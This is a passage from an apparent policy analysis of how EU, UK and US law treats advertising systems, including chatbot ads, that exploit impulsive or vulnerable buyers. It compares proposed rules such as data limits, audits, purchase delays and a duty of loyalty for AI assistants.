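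To show material distortion, an investigator has to compare what people did with what they would have done without the ad. Suppose a platform withholds the ad from a random half of 20,000 people who have deleted the game at least twice. Over three months, those who can still see the ad spend an average of €30 each, and the others spend €12. The ad has caused €18 of extra spending per person. But a reminder to reorder contact lenses also raises spending without impairing anyone's decisions, so the investigator still needs evidence that this ad did impair them. Delaying coin purchases until the next day, then reminding people and checking how many still buy, could provide that evidence.

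An average loss of €18 can include significant harm to a few people. If 4% of the group did all the extra spending, each of them lost €450. The investigator should therefore compare how many people in each half spent several hundred euros, as well as the averages. The Act's preamble helps the case for significant harm, because it recognises financial harm and harm that accumulates over time. A single purchase of $80 shoes would almost certainly not count as significant harm.

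An ad system could therefore meet the four-part test and still fall outside both bans. The guidelines note that a system the AI Act permits may be unlawful under other EU laws, several of which require less proof.

### What the Digital Services Act forbids

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, regulates online platforms in the EU. Some of its advertising rules require no proof of harm or distortion. Article 28 bans a platform from using personal data to profile a user for ads if it is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. If a platform showed a 14-year-old in France a beauty ad because she had just deleted a selfie, an investigator would need to prove what data the system used and that the platform was reasonably certain she was a minor. The investigator would not need to prove that the ad worked or that she was more susceptible at that moment.

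Article 26 similarly bans ads based on profiling with sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. The ban might cover the slot-machine game if the model used a record that revealed a gambling disorder. It is harder to apply if the model used deletions and reinstallations, which may indicate a disorder but may also mean that the player needed storage space. It becomes harder to prove that data are sensitive as the proxy becomes more indirect, although the effect on the player may be the same.

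The Act's ban on manipulative design, in Article 25, covers interfaces that deceive people or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers, and these include most tactics that pressure people to buy, even though countdown clocks and misleading buttons seem to fit the ban's wording. The ban may also not cover the choice of who sees an ad, if that choice doesn't count as part of an interface.

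Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to users' mental well-being. The Act expressly extends this duty to the systems that select ads. The Commission can order access to a platform's data and algorithms, so it could obtain the delivery records that outside auditors lack.

The European Commission's cases on addictive design under the Digital Services Act have focused on unpaid content. In 2024 TikTok agreed to withdraw from the EU a scheme that rewarded people for watching videos, after the Commission opened proceedings over concerns that it might be addictive. In May 2024 the Commission also began investigating whether Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in children. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations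 breached the Act. TikTok rejected the finding. Companies can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision.

The TikTok finding rests largely on the duty to assess and reduce risk. A similar case against an ad system would be easier to prove than one under the AI Act, because the Commission would not have to prove that a particular player lost €450. It could ask whether the platform had checked for ads that follow people who are trying to quit, and what it did about them.

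### Unfair practices and the average consumer

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive dates from 2005 and doesn't mention AI, but it may suit ads that exploit impulses better than the newer laws. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. Material distortion means appreciably impairing consumers' ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made. The directive doesn't require significant harm, so it can apply to an $80 purchase.

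It is difficult to decide whose decision to examine. Courts normally consider the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, but an ad that tempts only one person in twenty may not sway that consumer. Mooij and Puri (2025), in *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, ask what this standard means for someone using a chatbot, and whether a reasonable person should suspect a commercial motive even when looking up a recipe for apple pie.

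Two developments make the standard more flexible. In its 2021 guidance on the directive, the Commission accepted that the benchmark for a highly personalised practice could even be the single person it targeted. In *Compass Banca* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that an average consumer may have cognitive biases that impair their decisions, though a bias doesn't by itself make a practice unfair. An investigator could therefore use evidence of present bias without having to argue that the buyers were unusually weak.

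The directive also protects clearly identifiable groups who are vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on them. In the slot-machine example, nobody has noticed the pattern, but if both companies received an audit revealing it, neither could plausibly call the effect unforeseeable.

Mooij and Puri suggest classifying prompts instead of people, so that the law would protect a question about getting over a break-up from exploitation, but not one about apple pie. OpenAI's later rule against ads in sensitive conversations is similar, although it is a company policy. Mooij and Puri note the drawback that the developer's software would then determine who counts as vulnerable. As an alternative, they suggest limiting how much personal history a chatbot may use for ads, perhaps to ten data points. This limit would be clearer, but one well-chosen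 data point, such as a recent attempt to quit gambling, could do more harm than nine others.

### A gambler, a bookmaker and the meaning of consent

A British lawsuit comes closest to the slot-machine example. A former problem gambler known as RTM sued Sky Betting and Gaming over its marketing from 2017 to early 2019. The company sent him an average of two marketing emails a day, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025). He reportedly lost more than £45,000 over ten years.

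Decision Marketing's *High Court rules against 'parasitic' online ad profiling* reports evidence that the company held around 500 continuously updated data points on each customer, such as their favourite time of day for gambling. Its models predicted which pre-match bettors would also bet during matches, and which bingo players would try side games. Other models flagged customers with "abnormally high activity" on a product so that the company could improve its offers to them.

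A flag of this kind shows that the ad system selects for heavy gambling, but some heavy gamblers, such as wealthy enthusiasts, may be able to stop. To test whether the system also selects for being unable to stop, an auditor would again have to compare equally heavy gamblers, only some of whom had tried to stop.

RTM's case depended on consent, which British law requires for marketing emails and advertising cookies. He had clicked "accept and close" on a cookie banner and, according to the company's records, later ticked boxes confirming that he had read its new terms. In January 2025 the High Court judge, Mrs Justice Collins Rice, ruled that this was not valid consent. She found that he hadn't considered the matter, that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy, and that the company's evidence of consent did not meet the required standard. She accepted that he had wanted the marketing,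 and perhaps even craved it, but her approach in effect required consent to be a free choice rather than a craving.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 21 April 2026. In *RTM v Bonne Terre Limited & Anor* (2026), Lord Justice Warby held that the test for consent is objective. A company must show that the person did something that signified agreement, and that the agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what was in the person's mind, and the person's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they consented.

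His main practical objection was that companies couldn't know whether they were complying. The High Court had treated consent as a matter of quality, but nobody could say how to measure that quality or how much of it was enough. This is a serious objection to any law based on considered preference, because a company that needs permission before sending an email has to know which buyers would have changed their minds, and a randomised delay can only show how many.

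The appeal also showed a limit of cookie rules. The bookmaker had built its profiles for direct marketing mainly from customers' own transactions, and there was no evidence that it had used cookies for the emails RTM complained about. If a gambler had refused every cookie, the bookmaker would still have had a detailed record of when and how he bet.

The Court of Appeal sent RTM's case back to the High Court, where his separate argument that the company processed his data unfairly was still undecided. In remarks that weren't part of the binding decision, Warby suggested that processing might be unfair if a company knew, or should have known, that something had compromised a person's ability to choose. Lewis Silkin's *Consent is objective not subjective* (2026) advises companies to watch this argument. Unfairness is a better basis for such a claim than lack of consent, because a court can then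 consider what the company's own data revealed.

It could still be difficult to prove that a company "should have known". In another case, *Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, reported by CaseMine, a gambler sued Betfair for failing to stop him. The judge found that the company neither knew nor ought to have known about his problem, and that he hadn't proved causation anyway. A court could ask for a test of the company's records instead of relying on what its staff noticed. If a simple model trained on the data available at the time would have identified the claimant as a likely problem gambler, a company already using far more elaborate models to sell him bets would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known.

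An ad system can also be judged under British consumer law. In April 2025, the unfair-trading provisions of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the rules that Britain had taken from the EU directive. The Act's definition of vulnerability includes a person's circumstances, as well as age, health and credulity. A weak moment after an attempt to quit fits this definition much more easily than it fits any of the categories in the EU's AI Act.

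### Britain's data rules for chatbot ads

The central finding of the ICO's November 2026 report, *AdTech 3.0*, is that language models and AI agents don't create new data protection requirements for advertising. Companies still need consent wherever the existing rules require it. They must also make sure people can recognise an ad and understand how their prompts, earlier conversations or inferred interests may have affected it.

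If a user tells a chatbot about a bad week and later sees an ad for shoes, a "Sponsored" label identifies the ad but doesn't explain that the conversation led to it. The ICO also expects companies to obtain evidence of how their suppliers' systems use data, rather than rely on labels or assurances in a contract. The game's maker would therefore have reason to ask the platform what data its model had learned to use.

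The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine under the electronic marketing rules 35-fold and kept the consent requirement for advertising cookies (Rijo 2026, *Data (Use and Access) Act*). But these rules govern how a company obtains and uses information, so the most profitable customers of a fully compliant company may still be people who wish they could stop buying.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

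The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The FTC relies mainly on a broad ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. Presenting a chatbot's paid recommendations as impartial advice would be a fairly straightforward case of deception, and the FTC wouldn't have to show that consumers acted on impulse.

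An honest ad for the slot-machine game would have to be unfair instead. The FTC must prove three things:

1. The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Substantial injury is easier to prove than the AI Act's significant harm, because the FTC can add up small losses. If the game's ads cost a million people $18 each, the total is $18 million. It is harder to prove that people couldn't have avoided the loss. The game's maker would argue that anyone can ignore an ad. The FTC could reply that these people had taken the obvious precaution of deleting the game, and that the system responded by advertising it to them again.

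Past cases offer only partial support for challenging ads that exploit impulses. In 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay $245 million over a design that the FTC alleged had tricked players into unwanted purchases, sometimes with a single press of a button. Unlike a player who presses the wrong button, someone who gives in to an ad has chosen to buy, at least for a moment, so a case based on impulse alone would be new for the FTC.

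### When a platform can claim immunity

Section 230 may also block claims by private plaintiffs and states if those claims treat a platform as the publisher of someone else's content. In the slot-machine example, it wouldn't protect the game's maker, which wrote the ad. The platform would argue that it only published the ad and chose its audience.

Federal appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects platforms when their algorithms choose what users see. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), the Second Circuit held that using algorithms to match content with users was part of publishing. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit treated recommendations as TikTok's own expression and therefore unprotected. Both cases concerned unpaid posts. A platform has a weaker claim to immunity if its own AI wrote the ad, as the investment-scam case against Meta suggests.

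Lawsuits over games that imitate casinos have already tested another way around the immunity. In September 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss claims against Apple, Google and Meta over such games on their services, reasoning that processing players' payments isn't publishing. The ruling didn't decide whether the companies had broken the law, but it suggests that a plaintiff may do better to focus on how a platform earns money from the game than on how it chose the ad's audience.

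### State laws and two verdicts

In some states the game itself may be illegal. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that the virtual chips in a casino-style game counted as things of value under Washington's gambling law, even though players couldn't cash them in. Washington also lets people sue to recover money lost to illegal gambling, so a player there might get the money back without proving anything about impulse, vulnerability or ad delivery.

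State privacy laws limit the data available to an ad system. Maryland's law, in effect since October 2025, strictly limits data collection in ways that may affect behavioural advertising, according to Lewis Silkin's *Adtech regulatory update* (2026). California has brought cases over how companies let people opt out. But a right to opt out does little for naive buyers, who expect to resist the ads and so see little reason to use it.

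Two jury verdicts in March 2026 showed that claims about platform design can succeed. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law in a case about children's safety. In Los Angeles, a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Neither jury had to decide whether an ad system exploited anyone's impulses, and verdicts can change on appeal.

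The Los Angeles plaintiff built her case on features the companies designed, such as endless feeds, rather than on particular posts. Someone harmed by the slot-machine ads could try the same approach by challenging the decision to train a model on purchases without checking whether it targeted people trying to quit. They would still have to show that this decision caused their losses. For that, they would need the platform's delivery records and, ideally, a holdout test.

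## Comparing proposed rules

Much of current law might not cover the slot-machine game, because its ad is honest, its players are adults and nobody planned to target people who were trying to quit. New rules could limit the data an ad system uses, change what it is trained to maximise or control who receives its ads. They could also require disclosure, slow down purchases, require AI assistants to act in their users' interests or give auditors access to company records. The most important current proposal is the EU's Digital Fairness Act, which would do some of these things.

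### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not taken positions when the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) analysed it the next day. On 3 December, Pliauškaitė wrote in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that it remained to be seen how EU legislators would shape the text. The Act would apply 12 months after entering into force.

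The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive with a regulation, which applies directly in every EU country. According to the Commission, this change is legally required before consumer law can be enforced at EU level in specific cases. In those cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Article 12 would ban companies from using profiling to target ads at people they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. It would also ban targeting that relies on sensitive data, such as health data. The Digital Services Act already forbids both practices on online platforms, so Article 12 would change little on platforms such as Instagram and would mainly affect other businesses.

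The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a broader ban on personalised ads that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities but, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, Article 12 doesn't include it. That ban would have fitted the slot-machine game much better, because the game's players are adults and their deletions may not count as sensitive data.

However, the Act would widen the definition of a vulnerable consumer. Article 5(3) adds "any specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes the recognition that personal circumstances can make someone vulnerable. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), by Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, argues that exhaustion, loneliness and financial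 pressure can all change how people respond to commercial pressure. Addiction to the slot-machine game might be grave enough to meet the new definition, but the midnight shoe buyer's tiredness almost certainly would not be.

The technology industry argues that the definition would force companies to monitor people. The trade association CCIA Europe says that companies expected to foresee addiction or financial distress might have to process sensitive data to detect them (Peters, *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, 2026). The Austrian advertising association IAB objects similarly to rules based on users' emotional state (medianet, *iab kritisiert Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

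This is a reasonable concern for a small shop that knows little about its customers. It is less convincing for a platform whose model already uses deletions to decide when to advertise a game, because the platform could look for harmful patterns in the data it already uses. Article 12 also states that companies don't have to process extra data to find out whether someone is a minor.

### What each kind of rule could reach

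| What the rule changes | Example | Part of the four-part test it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | No behavioural profiling for ads | Selection | Ads that tempt people without using their history |
| Objective | Ad ranking that takes regret into account | Selection and loss | Harm that buyers don't recognise or report |
| Audience | No betting ads for people who have excluded themselves | Selection | People who never sign up |
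| Disclosure | An explanation of why a product appears first | Mechanism, if it depends on hidden influence | Temptation that people can see |
| Speed of purchase | A delay before someone can use virtual coins | Mechanism | Urges that outlast the delay |
| Loyalty | No sponsored steering by AI assistants | Mechanism and selection | Separate ads beside the answer |
| Access to records | Independent audits of ad delivery | Evidence on all four parts | Nothing changes unless someone acts on the findings |

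### Limiting the data

A ban on behavioural profiling would still allow contextual ads, but a shoe shop couldn't target people based on their late-night purchases. The Banning Surveillance Advertising Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2022 but not passed, would have imposed roughly this limit. In *Eine verpasste Chance* ("A Missed Opportunity"), Dachwitz (2026) criticises the Digital Fairness Act for leaving Europeans unprotected from online tracking and data trading.

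Such a ban would remove many of the proxies that let a system find impulsive people without labelling them as impulsive. The evidence that it would reduce regretted purchases is weak. Fraud complaints fell after Apple limited tracking, but fraud is a different harm from regretted purchases. The trial by Acquisti, Cheyre and Firullo comparing personalised with contextual ads should provide more relevant evidence.

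Legislators could also restrict how companies use what people tell chatbots. Utah's House Bill 452, passed in 2025, forbids companies that offer mental health chatbots from using people's messages to choose or tailor ads for other products. A similar rule for all chatbots would stop companies from using a message about a bereavement, for example, to target ads.

But a complete ban would prevent some useful protection. If someone tells a chatbot they have promised themselves not to buy more shoes, an ad system that can't use the message can't respond by withholding shoe ads. The law could allow companies to use chats only to withhold ads. It would need to limit this exception to withholding all ads or whole categories chosen by the user, because a company that can withhold any ad it likes can effectively choose which ads the user sees.

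### Changing the objective

Even with less data, a system trained on sales will favour impulse purchases wherever they raise sales. A rule could require platforms to include returns, complaints or later buyer surveys in their ranking. Alibaba has already used predicted refunds in one of its recommender systems, and Google adjusted its search auction to account for satisfaction after a click.

A rule that prescribes a formula would be easy to game. If a platform had to favour products with few returns, a shop could improve its ranking by making returns expensive. Regulators would also struggle to write one formula that suits shoes, takeaway meals and virtual coins.

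A better rule would require platforms to measure an outcome, such as regretted purchases, and let them decide how to improve it. A platform could survey a random sample of users each month and report the number of regretted purchases per 1,000 people. If a new ranking model raised that number in a randomised test, the platform would have to fix the model or justify keeping it. People also regret purchases for unrelated reasons, such as faulty shoes, but in a large enough test this regret should affect both groups about equally unless the new model promotes more faulty shoes.

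### Protecting particular audiences

A platform could block betting ads for gamblers who have joined a self-exclusion scheme without inferring vulnerability from their behaviour. The scheme could convert each member's email address into a code, and the platform could do the same with its users' addresses, then block the ads on accounts whose codes match. The platform would learn which users had joined the scheme, so the law would have to forbid it from using that information for anything else.

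This approach respects people's stated preferences, but it misses naive gamblers, who never sign up. It would also miss the slot-machine game if the law didn't classify it as gambling. A broader register could let people block ads for casino-style games, alcohol or payday loans, whatever their legal classification.

Protecting minors is more complicated because a company has to know who is a minor. The Digital Fairness Act leaves age checks to a separate proposal, the EU KIDS Act. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), the think tank CERRE had recommended relying on existing guidance under the Digital Services Act.

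CERRE also warns that overly intrusive rules on addictive design could push vulnerable users towards less safe services. Blocking betting ads is less likely to have this effect than blocking access to betting, because a gambler could still visit a licensed site.

### When disclosure helps the platform

Labels barely reduced steering in the e-book experiment. Another approach is to make platforms explain how they decide what to show. In *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation*, Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr (2026) model shoppers who understand such an explanation perfectly. The platform in their model sells two products, earns more from one and chooses which each shopper sees first.

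Suppose a familiar shoe is worth $50 to everyone, after subtracting its price. A new shoe, which earns the platform more, is worth $100 to the people it suits and nothing to everyone else. One shopper in five always buys the first shoe they see. The others can look at the second shoe, but this takes effort they count as a $20 loss. Anyone who looks at the new shoe has a 50% chance of learning from the reviews whether it suits them.

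If the algorithm is secret, the platform does best by showing everyone the new shoe first. Disclosure changes what it pays to do. The model gives these results for 1,000 shoppers:

| Share of shoppers the new shoe suits | Algorithm | New shoes sold | Average benefit per shopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | Secret | 296 | $35.52 |
| 24% | Disclosed | 576 | $40.72 |
| 6% | Secret | 224 | $26.88 |
| 6% | Disclosed | 244 | $26.60 |

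When the new shoe suits 24% of shoppers, the platform shows it first to 800 of every 1,000, including all 240 it suits. Those 800 shoppers know that it has a 30% chance of suiting them. Buying it is worth $30 on average, the same as buying the familiar shoe, which is worth $50 but takes $20 of effort to get. This is just enough to persuade them to buy the new shoe when the reviews don't settle the question. The other 200 shoppers see the familiar shoe first and avoid wasting effort on a new shoe that doesn't suit them. Both the platform and its customers gain.

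When the new shoe suits only 6%, the platform does better by reversing the order. It shows the new shoe first to 900 people it doesn't suit, because some of them will buy whatever comes first. It shows the familiar shoe first to the other 100, including all 60 whom the new shoe suits. Shoppers who see the familiar shoe first therefore have a reason to look at the new one. The platform sells more new shoes, but shoppers are slightly worse off on average.

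Requiring more disclosure doesn't necessarily help shoppers. If the platform can recommend products separately from ranking them, and has to disclose how it makes those recommendations, it will use the recommendations to persuade shoppers and always rank the more profitable product first. Shoppers then end up no better off than when the platform kept its algorithm secret.

These results depend on shoppers understanding the algorithm and responding rationally, so the model provides no evidence about impulsive buying. It shows that greater transparency can raise a platform's profit without necessarily helping consumers. Regulators should therefore test both whether people understand a disclosure and whether it improves their purchases.

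### Slowing down the purchase

A delay can reduce impulse buying, but its effect depends on whether it comes before or after the order. In the earlier example of present bias, a purchase looks worth +1.2 at the moment of buying and −3.6 the day before. Someone who has to order virtual coins a day before using them would not buy them. But if the game makes the person wait a day before ordering and then delivers the coins at once, the purchase will again look worth +1.2 unless the urge has faded.

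Buyers already have to wait for most shoes to be delivered, although some of the pleasure may come from the buying itself. A compulsory delay would matter more for virtual coins and bets, which people can use immediately.

Whether a delay helps buyers overall depends on how many good purchases it stops along with the mistaken ones. With the earlier $60 gadget, a mistaken purchase leaves the buyer $40 worse off and a good one leaves them $10 better off. A delay that prevents 200 purchases therefore helps buyers overall if more than 40 of them would have been mistakes. This calculation leaves out the inconvenience to people who wait and then buy anyway.

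The Digital Fairness Act relies more on information and user controls. Article 14 would require games to show the real-money value of items priced in virtual currency, so a slot-machine player would see the cost in euros before spending coins. For addictive features such as autoplay and endless scrolling, Article 17 would mainly require companies to let users turn them off.

Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered requiring companies to turn off such features by default, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that people opt in to these features. That figure excludes respondents who opposed action, so it is a poor guide to what consumers in general want. The default still matters for naive users, who are unlikely to look for an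 off switch.

### Requiring assistants to be loyal

The legal scholar Christoph Busch argued that the Digital Fairness Act should explicitly regulate AI agents that make purchases for people (MLex, *Regulate autonomous AI agents under EU Digital Fairness Act, research paper says*, 2025). The published proposal for the Act addresses such agents. A stricter rule would require an assistant to act in its user's interests. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), by Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, proposes a similar duty for companies that hold personal data.

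A duty of loyalty could cover tactics that labels miss, such as describing a competing product unfairly or failing to ask a relevant question. In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) explain that a product mention is relatively easy to identify and disclose. It is harder to detect influence that works by changing how a chatbot frames information, what the user does next or what the user comes to prefer over time.

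Qiu and Mei measure commercial influence by comparing what happens with and without it. Suppose an assistant recommends a sponsored shoe in 60% of test conversations, but in 20% of the same conversations after an auditor removes the sponsorship. The sponsorship therefore raises the recommendation rate by 40 percentage points. A loyalty rule could require that difference to be close to zero.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argue that a company can't be loyal to users if its duty to shareholders requires it to profit at users' expense. This is a serious objection to imposing a broad duty of loyalty on an advertising company. A narrower duty could forbid the company to let payment influence its assistant's recommendations, while still allowing subscriptions and separate, labelled ads. An auditor could check compliance without deciding whether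 every answer served the user's best interests.

### Opening the records

All of these rules would be easier to enforce if independent researchers could inspect ad delivery. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that the Digital Services Act has so far failed to increase transparency about whether large platforms' safeguards prevent their ad systems from harming people. It also identifies gaps in EU law and suggests that filling them could improve transparency and user control.

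A stronger audit rule could require a platform to record which ads each person was eligible for, which one it showed and what happened next. It could also require randomised tests of high-risk ads, such as the one for the slot-machine game.

These records would be highly sensitive. To protect privacy, researchers could send their analysis to the platform and receive only totals. A regulator would need to inspect a sample of the underlying records to check that the platform hadn't left anything out. This arrangement would also protect most trade secrets, because the platform wouldn't have to publish its model.

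More broadly, the industry argues that the EU should enforce its existing laws before adding new ones. Peters reports that CCIA Europe warns that several authorities would oversee similar practices under different laws. Domínguez de Olazábal replies that deceptive design has spread even though existing law often forbids it, and that clear bans would spare regulators complex legal assessments. The industry's argument is weaker as an objection to audits, because better records would help regulators enforce existing laws.

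### Who pays for the restrictions

Limits on data could be especially costly for small advertisers. Suppose a small shop earns $15 from each pair of shoes before advertising costs and spends $10 per sale on personalised ads. If contextual ads take 60% more impressions to make a sale, its advertising cost rises to $16 and it loses $1 on every pair. A large chain might accept this loss because it expects customers to return, while the small shop might have to stop advertising.

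The small shop's costs may not rise this much in practice. If every advertiser loses access to personal data, they may bid less for ads, which would lower prices. But online shops that depended on Meta suffered losses after Apple limited tracking, which suggests that some small businesses would be hurt.

Free services would also lose revenue. Meta's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was at most about $7 per user per month, so a rule that cut it by 10% would cost Meta at most about 70 cents per user a month. Meta could probably absorb this, but a small news site that depends on personalised ads might have to charge readers or close. Estimates of how much publishers earn from tracking vary too widely to predict how many sites would have to do either.

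According to Domínguez de Olazábal, the Commission's impact assessment estimates that the Digital Fairness Act's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers each year, including the value of lost time. That is about €30 per person in the EU. The estimate covers many practices besides advertising, so it can't show whether a ban on personalised ads would be worth its cost.

Rules on audits and ranking objectives could spare small advertisers much of the direct cost by applying only to the largest platforms. An audit that costs €1 million a year would be trivial for Meta but could bankrupt a small app. The rules could use the same size threshold as the strictest duties in the Digital Services Act.
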